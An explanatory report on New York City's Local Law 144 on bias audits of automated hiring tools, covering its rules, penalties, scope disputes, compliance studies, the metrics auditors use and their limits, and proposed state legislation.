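# New York City's Local Law 144 on AI in hiring: compliance and enforcement since 2023

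## What the law requires and who decides whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, which the statute calls an "automated employment decision tool", or AEDT. An employer may not use an AEDT unless an independent auditor has checked, within the past year, whether its results differ by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of this check, which the statute calls a "bias audit", and tell candidates about the tool. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, counted the law among the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system.

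The City Council passed the law on November 10, 2021. The mayor returned it unsigned in December, and it took effect on January 1, 2023. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) is about four pages long and left many details to the enforcing agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP published draft rules in September 2022 and a second draft on December 23. By then it had postponed enforcement until April 15, 2023, as JD Supra reported. On April 6 it issued the final rules and postponed enforcement again, to July 5, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* (2023). The law was therefore in effect but not enforced for the first half of 2023.

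### The employer's duties

An employer first decides for itself whether it uses an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). The statute defines an AEDT as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The definition generally excludes spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets. The statute does not require the employer to register the tool, or to tell the city if it decides the law does not apply.

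DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), applies the law to jobs at a New York City office, even part time, and to fully remote jobs associated with one. The law covers screening at any stage, not just the final choice, but only for people who have applied for a specific position. It doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank or picks out people to invite to apply.

If the tool is an AEDT, the employer needs a bias audit no more than a year old. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. DCWP does not approve auditors. A vendor may commission the audit of its own product, which is often the practical route, but the employer remains legally responsible.

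The audit should use historical data, meaning records from using the tool on real candidates. The DCWP *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets several employers share one audit if each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that is not historical. DCWP set no threshold for statistical significance and no standards for test data.

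Before using the tool, the employer must publish the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the results for each group and the date it begins using the tool. A link from the employment section of its website is enough. The posting must stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

The last duty is to tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using an AEDT, that the employer will use one and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Employers disliked the wait. In DCWP's first comment docket, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the hospital system NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and asked for a healthcare exemption. It did not get one, but most employers have to wait only once, because a general notice on the careers page satisfies the rule and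 DCWP counts the ten days from the posting of that notice, not of each job. Candidates may therefore never receive an individual message.

The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rules do not require the employer to provide one. Mike Fetzer, a commenter in the 2022 docket, asked why an employer must give instructions for requesting something it can refuse. The final rules kept both provisions but reworded the first so that the instructions cover an alternative process "or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, if available".

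### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that advances some candidates and not others, the basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's candidates who advance. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The women's impact ratio is therefore 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, and the men's is 1.

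Many tools produce scores instead. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. If 55 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. DCWP's sample tables list 14 combined groups.

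The figure of 0.8 matters because a federal rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a lower impact ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed out in the 2022 comments that selection rates of 1.5% and 2% violate the rule, though they differ by half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% do not, though they differ by 19 points. Jiahao Chen, who runs an algorithm-auditing consultancy, traced the threshold to a 1971 meeting of a California commission, where it was a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. He added that courts have found it neither necessary nor sufficient for showing discrimination.

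Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other passing score. One example in the DCWP notice is an invented audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The example shows how to do an audit and does not suggest that the employer should stop using the tool. DCWP's guidance explicitly says that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

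### Penalties, and how to count them

The statute sets a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and for each additional one on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later violation. Within those limits, the *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York lists $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 after that, with somewhat higher amounts for employers that default. These sums are trivial for a large company unless they multiply, so the rules for counting violations matter more than the amounts.

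Each day of using a tool without a current audit or a posted summary is a separate violation. If an employer does this for 30 days and the days count as first, second, third and later violations, the penalty schedule gives $375 + $1,350 + (28 × $1,500) = $43,725. But the schedule also defines a repeat violation as one by an employer that has pleaded guilty, lost or settled under the same provision within two years. On that wording, all 30 days in a first case might be first violations, for a total of $11,250, but the $375 penalty for each of days 2 to 30 would then be below the statute's $500 minimum for subsequent violations.

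The law is even less clear about how to count notice violations. Failure to provide "any notice to a candidate or an employee" is a separate violation, which could mean one violation for each kind of notice or one for each person. At the first-violation rate, an employer that failed to give 1,000 applicants one kind of notice could owe either $375 or $375,000. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, read notice violations as accruing daily too, although the statute applies its "each day" language only to the audit and posting duties.

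### The same tool, covered and not covered

These duties and penalties apply only if the tool is an AEDT, which for most hiring software depends on the phrase "substantially assist or replace". Under the final rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

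All three tests concern how the employer uses the output, so the same software can be an AEDT at one company and not at another. Suppose two companies license the same program for scoring résumés. The first interviews the applicants with the top 20 scores. It relies on the output alone, so it needs an audit. At the second, a recruiter also reads and scores every résumé, and the recruiter's score counts for 60% and the program's for 40%. The second company doesn't have to get an audit, post the results or notify candidates, even though the program's score may have determined the outcome in many close cases.

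The second company can also come under the law without changing the software. In an example from the slides for New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), recruiters choose ten applicants to interview, and the program then removes those who are not a "good fit". The law applies because the program overrules the recruiters' choices.

The weighting test produces odd results. In *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), Data & Society shows that a score with 20% of the weight is covered if eight other factors have 10% each, while a score with 49% is apparently not covered if a single other factor has 51%. The New York Civil Liberties Union had already identified a "most absurd case" in the first draft, in which an employer could use two equally weighted AEDTs and neither would be subject to the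 law.

### How the definition got narrower

The first draft of the rules contained the same three tests, except that the third covered output an employer used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. Critics called this too narrow. DCWP deleted "or modify" in its second draft, saying it aimed to give the definition "greater focus". Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023) singled out this deletion as a target of objections at the January hearing.

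Critics made much the same objection, that the rules did not match how employers use these tools. Software filters and ranks candidates, and then a person decides. Council Member Selvena Brooks-Powers, who had voted for the law, told the *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023) that human decision making always plays some role in hiring and that a strict reading would give employers a loophole. Rafael Espinal of the Freelancers Union thought the limited scope would make the law "practically useless". In written comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that employers could avoid the law by labeling outputs as recommendations, even if managers rubber-stamped them. It wanted the rules to cover any output that was an important or significant factor.

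Among these critics, BABL AI sells algorithm audits and Credo AI sells compliance software, so both would gain financially from a broader law. Pymetrics, which also opposed the narrow definition, is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it was a hiring-technology company asking for audits across its own industry, though it presumably expected to compare well. The critics were making an informed guess about how many tools would escape the law. Data & Society called it a "strong suspicion", and BABL AI appealed to its own experience.

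Employers, by contrast, wanted looser rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to delete the second and third tests, so that the law would cover only tools that decide alone. It also wanted to exempt automated résumé searches and to replace published rates and ratios with a general "statement on adverse impact." ADP, the payroll and human resources company, had welcomed the three tests because they excluded "supplemental uses" of machine learning. But it wanted companies to be able to use their own staff as auditors, and it asked for at least 180 days between the final rules and enforcement.

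DCWP gave neither side much of what it wanted. It kept all three tests and did not restore "or modify". It also kept the outside auditors and the published numbers, and it allowed 90 days. The critics' clearest win was on a more technical definition. The second draft had covered only models whose developers refined them through cross-validation or with training and testing data. At the hearing, HireVue, a video-interview company, pointed out that cross-validation is optional, so a vendor could skip it and avoid the law. The final rules dropped that condition, but they still require that a computer, at least in part, identify the inputs and their relative importance. The law therefore still seems not to cover a simple program that counts keywords using weights a person chose, which was Credo AI's example of a biased tool that would be missed.

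Credo AI noted that very few organizations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a human decision, and that an employer could claim that human input came first. In its roundtable slides, the city advised employers to keep records of their tools and of the other methods they used to evaluate candidates, but only as a compliance tip. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's careers page cannot see those records, and so cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided it is exempt. A Cornell-led research team later named this situation "null compliance".

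## How many employers posted audits and what a missing audit means

About four months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for posted audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 transparency notices, which tell candidates that an employer uses an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). Cornell researchers led the study, *Null Compliance*, working with researchers from Data & Society and Consumer Reports.

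### How the students searched

The researchers started with 568 employers that had hired Cornell graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022, either one communication or information science major or at least two students from any major. They added the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers and some employers they knew from a pilot search. They then removed companies that were far from New York or had no presence in the United States, and randomly selected 391 of the remaining 511.

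The students came from a large lecture course and took part for extra credit. After an hour of training, they searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They searched between October 24 and November 9, 2023. In the first round, two students looked for each employer's documents. In the second, each student checked three more employers, with less overlap.

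The researchers told the students to record anything that might relate to the law, then checked what they found and removed the errors. Only 31% of the documents the students recorded as possible audit reports were actually audit reports. Consumer Reports also emailed the employers twice to ask whether the team had missed anything, and found two more audits that way. Twenty-six employers completed the survey, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

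| Employers | Searched | Audit reports | Transparency notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Eleven employers had posted both documents, seven had an audit but no visible notice, and two had a notice but no visible audit. The seven may still have complied with the law, because it lets employers send the notice by mail or email, and the students, who did not apply for any jobs, would never have received one.

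The 5% figure may be too high for employers of this kind because the team added the employers from its pilot to the list from which it drew the sample. By early August 2023, it had found audits from 14 employers. If the draw kept those 14 at the same rate as the rest, about 11 of them were among the 391, and they could account for more than half of the 18 audits. Some would have been on the Cornell list anyway. Without the pilot additions, the rate was probably between 2% and 5%.

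### Why the documents were hard to find

Students often ran out of time. On average they clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. The rules call for posting "in a clear and conspicuous manner", but employers put their documents in page footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable PDFs. Large companies posted them among privacy notices, financial audits, diversity reports and pay audits. One student found nothing after a long search of the site of a company that claimed to minimize unconscious bias.

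Some of the documents were confusing even once found. Several supposed notices told candidates that the company did not use AEDTs, or did not rely on them alone. The second statement doesn't exempt an employer, because the law also covers some tools that don't make the decision alone. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an AEDT.

Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audit reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. The typical report was a PDF of rates and ratios with minimal explanation, and only three of the notices mentioned what types of data the tool used. Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so there were only 13 different reports among the 18.

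### Seven reasons for a missing audit

In some other fields, "null compliance" means a total failure to comply. Wright and colleagues use it for something else, a gap in what the public can know, and they list seven possible explanations for missing documents:

1. The employer does not use an AEDT.
2. It uses one but does not know about the law.
3. It uses one but has decided that the law does not cover it.
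4. It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
5. It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk.
6. It has an audit and sends candidates the notice by email or post instead of putting it on a public page.
7. It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Whether a missing audit is legal depends on the reason. An employer that doesn't use an AEDT has done nothing wrong. An employer that uses one without publishing an audit summary is violating the law, even if it doesn't know about the law, is waiting for an auditor, or has done an audit but kept it private. Employers may send notices by email, which can explain a missing notice but not a missing audit, because the audit summary still has to be public. James Sherer, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, suggested to Fleischer-Black in *NYC AI Audit Law* that some companies might think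 they have to "publish" the summary only to candidates. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rules, which call for the summary to be publicly available on a website.

The third explanation is the most troublesome, because the employer may be wrong about whether the law applies. Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of the study, complained that employers had "almost unlimited discretion" in an interview quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients had set aside their audits after DCWP issued the final rules in April 2023. They reasoned that the law didn't cover their tools because people were involved enough in their decisions.

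Some of these employers may be wrong. K.C. Halm of Davis Wright Tremaine gave the example of a tool that discards most applications and leaves 30 résumés for people to read. People make the final choice, but the tool has arguably made the decision by itself for everyone it discarded. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an employer can also say that it weighs several factors equally when its managers in practice look mostly at the software's output, and it is unclear how anyone would find out.

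### Why 18 of 391 is not a violation rate

Of the 391 employers, 18 posted audits, a rate of 4.6%. The violation rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 were using tools the law covers. Assuming all 18 that posted were using such tools, the share of covered employers that failed to post would be 10% if 20 were covered and 91% if 200 were.

The count of 18 is also uncertain, because some employers may have posted audits they were not required to post. Wright and colleagues note that firms sometimes over-comply out of caution or to improve their reputation, and the employer with the long disclaimer may be an example.

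General figures on the use of hiring software don't show how many employers the law covers. Fleischer-Black mentions studies in which about 75% of large companies used automated hiring tools, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, cite an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software. Neither figure measures how much weight employers give the output, and coverage depends on that. The survey replies don't show how many employers are covered either, because the 26 employers that replied were about 7% of those that received the second email, they chose to answer, and the researchers could not check what they said.

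The posting rate also covers only employers that recruit at Cornell, as of the fall of 2023. These companies tend to offer professional jobs, and hiring software may work differently in fields such as retail or restaurants. Bias auditing was a new industry then, so some employers may have posted audits later. And a 30-minute search can miss an audit that exists, as it did with the two found through the emails.

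### Later counts

Other early searches also found few audits. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black reported audits from Bloomberg, Morgan Stanley, NBC Universal, The Hartford and Frito-Lay after an informal search that included the city's 20 largest employers and the client lists of auditing firms. A year later, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that about 25 companies had posted audits, two of which had since removed them. It relied on a crowd-sourced tracker, probably the one that members of the ACLU-led team maintained.

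Gerchick and colleagues produced the fullest count. They began searching in July 2023 and spent hundreds of hours over the next 18 months looking through employers' and auditors' websites, running keyword searches and comparing lists with other researchers. By early November 2024 they had found 44 audit reports posted by 31 organizations. Some of these organizations were vendors posting audits of their own products, so fewer than 31 were employers. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

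The rise from 18 to 31 audits does not show that compliance improved, because the Cornell count came from a sample of 391 employers, while the ACLU-led team accepted audits from anywhere. The law requires a new audit each year, so renewals are a better sign of what happened over time. The team could find 2024 versions of only 13 of 25 reports for 2023. The other employers may have let their audits lapse, stopped using the tool, or made the new report harder to find, and a few may not yet have been due for another.

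Old audits are hard to track because employers and auditors often post a new audit at the same web address, erasing the previous one. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from their data.

Theirs appears to be the latest full count. DCWP later reviewed 32 companies, but *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that DCWP took them from the Cornell and ACLU publications. Its review therefore did not search for new employers.

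### Employers that stopped using the tools

One employer told the Cornell-led team that it used AEDTs elsewhere but avoided them for New York City jobs to comply with the law. In 2024 Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that he had heard of employers giving up AI tools. Jey Kumarasamy of Luminos Law told Fleischer-Black in 2023 that he had seen employers discuss dropping the tools in the city but did not know whether any had.

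Employers can legally stop using a tool rather than audit it, and Wright and colleagues count this in the law's favor. They think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers examine what their tools do and whether they need them. But an employer that turns a tool off only for New York jobs can keep using it unaudited elsewhere. Its New York candidates go back to human screening, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure bias in human screening. Some of Schulman's clients worried that they would reach fewer diverse candidates without AI, particularly in private equity and investment banking, where firms have often hired through alumni networks and word of mouth. Wright and colleagues concede that less use of these tools could either increase or reduce discrimination.

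The only evidence that employers withdrew their tools is one survey reply and some secondhand accounts from lawyers. Somewhat more evidence, also mostly secondhand, suggests that employers kept their tools and decided that human involvement exempted them. White described several such clients, Sherer had heard the same argument from other organizations, and Kumarasamy attributed it to "many companies". More audits are therefore probably missing because employers considered themselves exempt than because they withdrew their tools.

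Ceasing to use an AEDT also doesn't justify taking its audit down right away, because the posting must stay up for six months after the tool's last use. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had removed its report before their study began, and they thought the employer might have stopped using AEDTs in the city. If it used the tool at all after July 5, 2023, the report should have stayed up until at least January 2024.

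### State bills on scope

Several bills in the New York State Legislature would change which tools need an audit. Two from the 2023–24 session, S7623 and A9315, would have covered AI that merely assists a human decision. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* (2024), employers could no longer avoid the requirements by having a person make the final choice, and candidates could sue both employers and software vendors. A9315, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2024), got as far as the Ways and Means Committee.

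Its successor in the New York State Senate is S185-A, the *Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act* (2025). It drops the word "substantially" and covers output that an employer uses "to assist or replace human decision making". The bill would cover an employer that escapes the city's law by giving a recruiter's score more weight than the software's. An outsider still could not tell whether an employer with no posted audit used any tool, but the employer would find it much harder to exempt itself.

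S185-A was still in committee in June 2026, according to PRIA's *Relates to restricting the use of electronic monitoring*. On May 11, Senator Gonzalez introduced another bill with the same title, S10290, which went to the Labor Committee (FastDemocracy, *S 10290*, 2026). The legislative session ended less than a month later.

A broader bill, S1169, which would require independent audits of "high risk" AI systems in general, got further. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169* shows that it passed the Senate in June 2025, died in the Assembly the following January and went to the Senate Finance Committee in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026), both houses passed S8706 in June 2026, but that bill would require companies to report each year on how AI affects their hiring. It still needed the governor's approval at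 that point.

Senator Comrie's S4394-A, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2025), would narrow the scope instead. It covers only AI built, sold or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision to hire, promote or fire someone, meaning it outweighs all other factors combined. The city's rules cover a tool that outweighs each other factor individually. The bill would also treat employers that comply with it as having complied with any local audit law. Employers would have to assess their tools each year and give the results to the attorney general on request, but the public would get only a general description of the tools and how the employer manages the risk of discrimination. The Senate sent the amended bill back to the Labor Committee in December 2025, according to Open States' *Establishes criteria for the sale of automated employment decision tools* (2025).

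## What the published audits measure and what they miss

The 44 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected contain 116 separate audits, because many reports cover several tools or types of job. Six researchers copied the results into one dataset, with a row for each demographic group. The team left errors in the reports uncorrected, such as a selection rate that did not match the numbers beside it. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each conducted the audits in 20% of the reports, and BABL AI conducted those in 16%. The law also covers promotion, but none of the audits dealt only with promotion tools.

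Basic facts were often missing. Employers must publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it for 86% of the audits. They could not identify the job for 62%, though the law does not require employers to state it. Some of the 13 reports that employers and vendors renewed in 2024 seemed to use data from the same period as the year before, which would mean they did not measure how the tool had performed since.

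### Whose applicants are in the data

Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and 16% used test data. For the other 9%, the researchers could not tell which kind was used.

Employers can share an audit, so the historical data in an audit does not have to come from the employer that posts it. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's data was in its audit.

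Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose nine companies each use a tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women and advance half of each group. A tenth company sets a higher cutoff and advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Its impact ratio for women is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is above 0.99, and all ten companies can post the pooled figure. Employers commonly set different cutoffs for the same tool.

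Pooling may also explain why different employers posted identical results. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include numbers from the same analyses, and Gerchick and colleagues call these repeated results "silent duplicates". All the duplicates were in audits by DCI, and all but one report concerned tools from the video-interview company HireVue. The researchers could not establish the cause, and the law allows employers to share an audit. But a job seeker comparing two of these companies may not realize that their numbers come from the same analysis.

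Some of the test data had no connection to the tool. One audit used a standard Python function to generate random scores for fictional applicants. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so with enough applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. The published summary must explain how the auditor obtained the test data, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that different methods can produce very different results.

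The rules also set no limit on where the data come from or how old they are. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, thought the mix of applicants in some published audits suggested that the data came from outside New York. They recommend using only hiring data from the past 12 months that are relevant to the city.

It can be hard to tell what an audit measured. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026), for example, used 95,715 of the firm's application records, but PwC had not yet deployed the tool. PwC calls these "historic data", although DCWP's definition of historical data covers only records from using the tool. The posting leaves unclear whether the auditor ran the tool on old applications or counted who had passed under the earlier process. If the auditor counted earlier results, the ratios describe the process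 the tool was about to replace. PwC also reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its use of the tool.

### How often impact ratios fall below 0.8

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the federal four-fifths rule, in 53% of audits. A Cornell-led study by Wright and colleagues found nine such ratios among 386. The two results are compatible because the first counts audits with at least one low ratio, while the second counts individual ratios.

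| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Single impact ratios | 2.3% were below 0.8 |
| Gerchick and colleagues | Sets of ratios (by sex, by race, or by both combined) | 23% had at least one below 0.8 |
| Gerchick and colleagues | Whole audits | 53% had at least one below 0.8 |

One audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. The 386 ratios in the Cornell-led study came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. The nine low ratios could all have been in one report or spread over nine, so between 8% and 69% of the reports contained at least one.

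Wright and colleagues also write that 96% of the published reports had ratios above 0.8. But their count of ratios gives 97.7%, and no whole number of reports out of 13 comes to 96%.

The samples also differ. More than a quarter of the audits in the larger study, by Gerchick and colleagues, were DCI's audits of HireVue tools at four companies, so the 53% figure depends heavily on one auditor and one vendor.

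All the low ratios in the larger study came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The 53% might have been higher if every auditor had followed DCWP's formula. Under that formula no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that did. DCI did most of these audits, and its ratios exceeded 1 because of the way it combined data. In another audit, the auditor seems to have ignored groups that made up less than 2% of the sample when choosing the highest rate. Suppose a very small group has a selection rate of 60% and two larger groups have 50% and 45%. The lowest group's ratio should be 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, but ignoring the small group raises it to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

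### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half. The rules don't allow auditors to infer this information, so the published ratio leaves these applicants out.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. If x applicants are of unknown group, and all of them might belong to the group in question, then that group's true selection rate lies within these bounds:

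selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

"Selected" and "applicants" count only the known members of the group. The lower bound assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper bound assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each bound by the top group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, another 50 applicants are of unknown group, and the top group's selection rate is 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If all 50 unknown applicants belong to the group and none were selected, its rate falls to 40 / 150, or about 0.27, for a ratio of 0.53. If all 50 belong to the group and all were selected, its rate rises to 90 / 150 = 0.6, for a ratio of 1.2. The ratio can exceed 1 because the calculation still divides by the other group's rate, even when this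 group's rate is higher.

By this method, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. The method makes an extreme assumption, as the researchers acknowledge. It puts every unknown applicant in one group, then puts them all in the next group, and so on. When the researchers instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, a group with a fifth of the known applicants would get 10 of the unknown ones instead of 50, and its range would narrow to between 0.73 and 0.91.

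The researchers preferred the wider bounds because earlier research suggested to them that applicants with missing data probably differ from other applicants. Neither percentage estimates how many ratios are really below 0.8. The researchers give no comparable figure for the ratios as published, so it is unclear how much of the 28% is due to missing data.

An employer can do better than either assumption, because it knows whether the applicants of unknown race advanced. PwC reported a ratio of 0.81 for Asian applicants, just above the threshold. Its table includes 3,668 more applicants of known sex than of known race. If all 3,668 were Asian and had failed, the ratio would be 0.75. But the totals show that at least 2,989 applicants of unknown race passed, so the true ratio is probably close to the published one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for applicants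 of unknown group, which would make this calculation unnecessary.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest groups often have no ratio. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of ratios were missing for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who want to abolish the exclusion, cite 2020 census figures in which six of the 14 combined race and sex groups each make up less than 2% of the city's population. DCWP adopted the exclusion because rates based on a few people are unreliable, and abolishing it would not solve that problem.

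### Why the median can miss bias

For tools that give scores, using the median as the cutoff amounts to assuming that the employer advances the top half of applicants. An employer with far more applicants than jobs may advance only the top few percent, and the groups may differ much more at that higher cutoff.

*Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023), by Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at Holistic AI, shows that an impact ratio of 1 can miss a disparity at a higher cutoff. In one example, two groups have normally distributed scores with the same average of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, a cutoff of 64 passes about 16% of the more varied group but only 1% of the other, and the ratio falls to about 0.06.

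They also tested real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a cutoff of 50 out of 100. They checked each model by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three, some group's ratio was below 0.8 at the real cutoff but not at the median, and in one the reverse was true. For one model, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cutoff. In another of the three, the difference was trivial, with 0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the cutoff. The two methods agreed in the other 16 comparisons, but this company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, where they should agree best.

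DCWP's first draft had compared average scores, which understated the disparities in all four cases. One auditor complained that switching to the median caused delays and extra work, but the change was an improvement. Filippi and colleagues propose going further by averaging the impact ratio over every possible cutoff or reporting the share of cutoffs at which it is at least 0.8. If the employer has a fixed cutoff, they recommend measuring the ratio at that cutoff.

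Even a well-measured impact ratio covers only one aspect of fairness. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that equal selection rates don't show that a tool judges qualifications accurately, and that the ratio doesn't capture what recruiters do before or after the tool runs.

### What auditors said about getting the data

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Vendors often hold the data, so auditors had to persuade vendors, which the law doesn't bind, to share it. One auditor described being "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what was needed. Others ran into non-disclosure agreements. Some clients shared little data until the first results showed a problem.

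The auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing their data. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied doing so. Some auditors reported that people still inferred race and sex from names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up roughly half the country's population.

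These anonymous accounts come from a small group, and not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part, so they cannot show how common such practices are. The published reports cannot show this either, because their tables of ratios don't indicate which records the auditor left out.

### Audits that employers did not post

Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit, according to Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews. They attribute this to legal risk, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. The law does not protect employers that publish from such claims.

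Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. That is more than the $365,000 iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle an EEOC case over software that rejected older applicants. But an employer's lawyers would compare the likely costs, and they might reasonably expect a federal lawsuit to cost more than occasional enforcement by the city.

If employers withhold bad results, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers do this, partly because few of their ratios were below 0.8, while auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tool with 30 ratios violates the rule if just one is below 0.8. The auditors' impression therefore fits the 53% in the larger study fairly well, and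 that figure also shows that many employers do post unfavorable results.

Some selective publication seems likely, but nobody knows how much. The better evidence comes from auditors who described audits that were not posted, and from a report that one employer took down before the Cornell-led study began. An archived copy of that report shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to the researchers, so its reason for removing the report is unknown.

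### What auditing firms stand to gain

Auditing firms have conflicting commercial interests. They gain from stricter and more complicated rules, which is relevant to some of the criticism above. Holistic AI sells audits, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for complying with this law. But auditors also have a reason to please the employer or vendor that chooses and pays them.

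Two interviewees told Groves and colleagues that advising companies paid better than auditing them. Interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor could do both and remain independent, and some pointed out that U.S. law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Some companies did their early audits in-house, on the theory that another department counted as independent.

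Some firms also gave tools favorable labels that the data could not support. BABL AI marked tools as having "passed" its standards, even in audits where the vast majority of applicants had no demographic data. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had marked a tool as failing. Another audit, based entirely on test data, displayed every result in green for "clear". Timko and Schmidt report that the state comptroller found possible violations involving audit quality and auditor independence. They work for DCI, and their article ends by offering its audit services.

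### Proposed changes

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. They propose a central public repository, a standard machine-readable format, and a ban on overwriting old reports to make audits easier to find and compare. Auditors would cover more characteristics, such as age and disability, show the uncertainty from missing data, and measure disparities at the cutoffs employers actually use. Employers would have to register an audit before using a tool.

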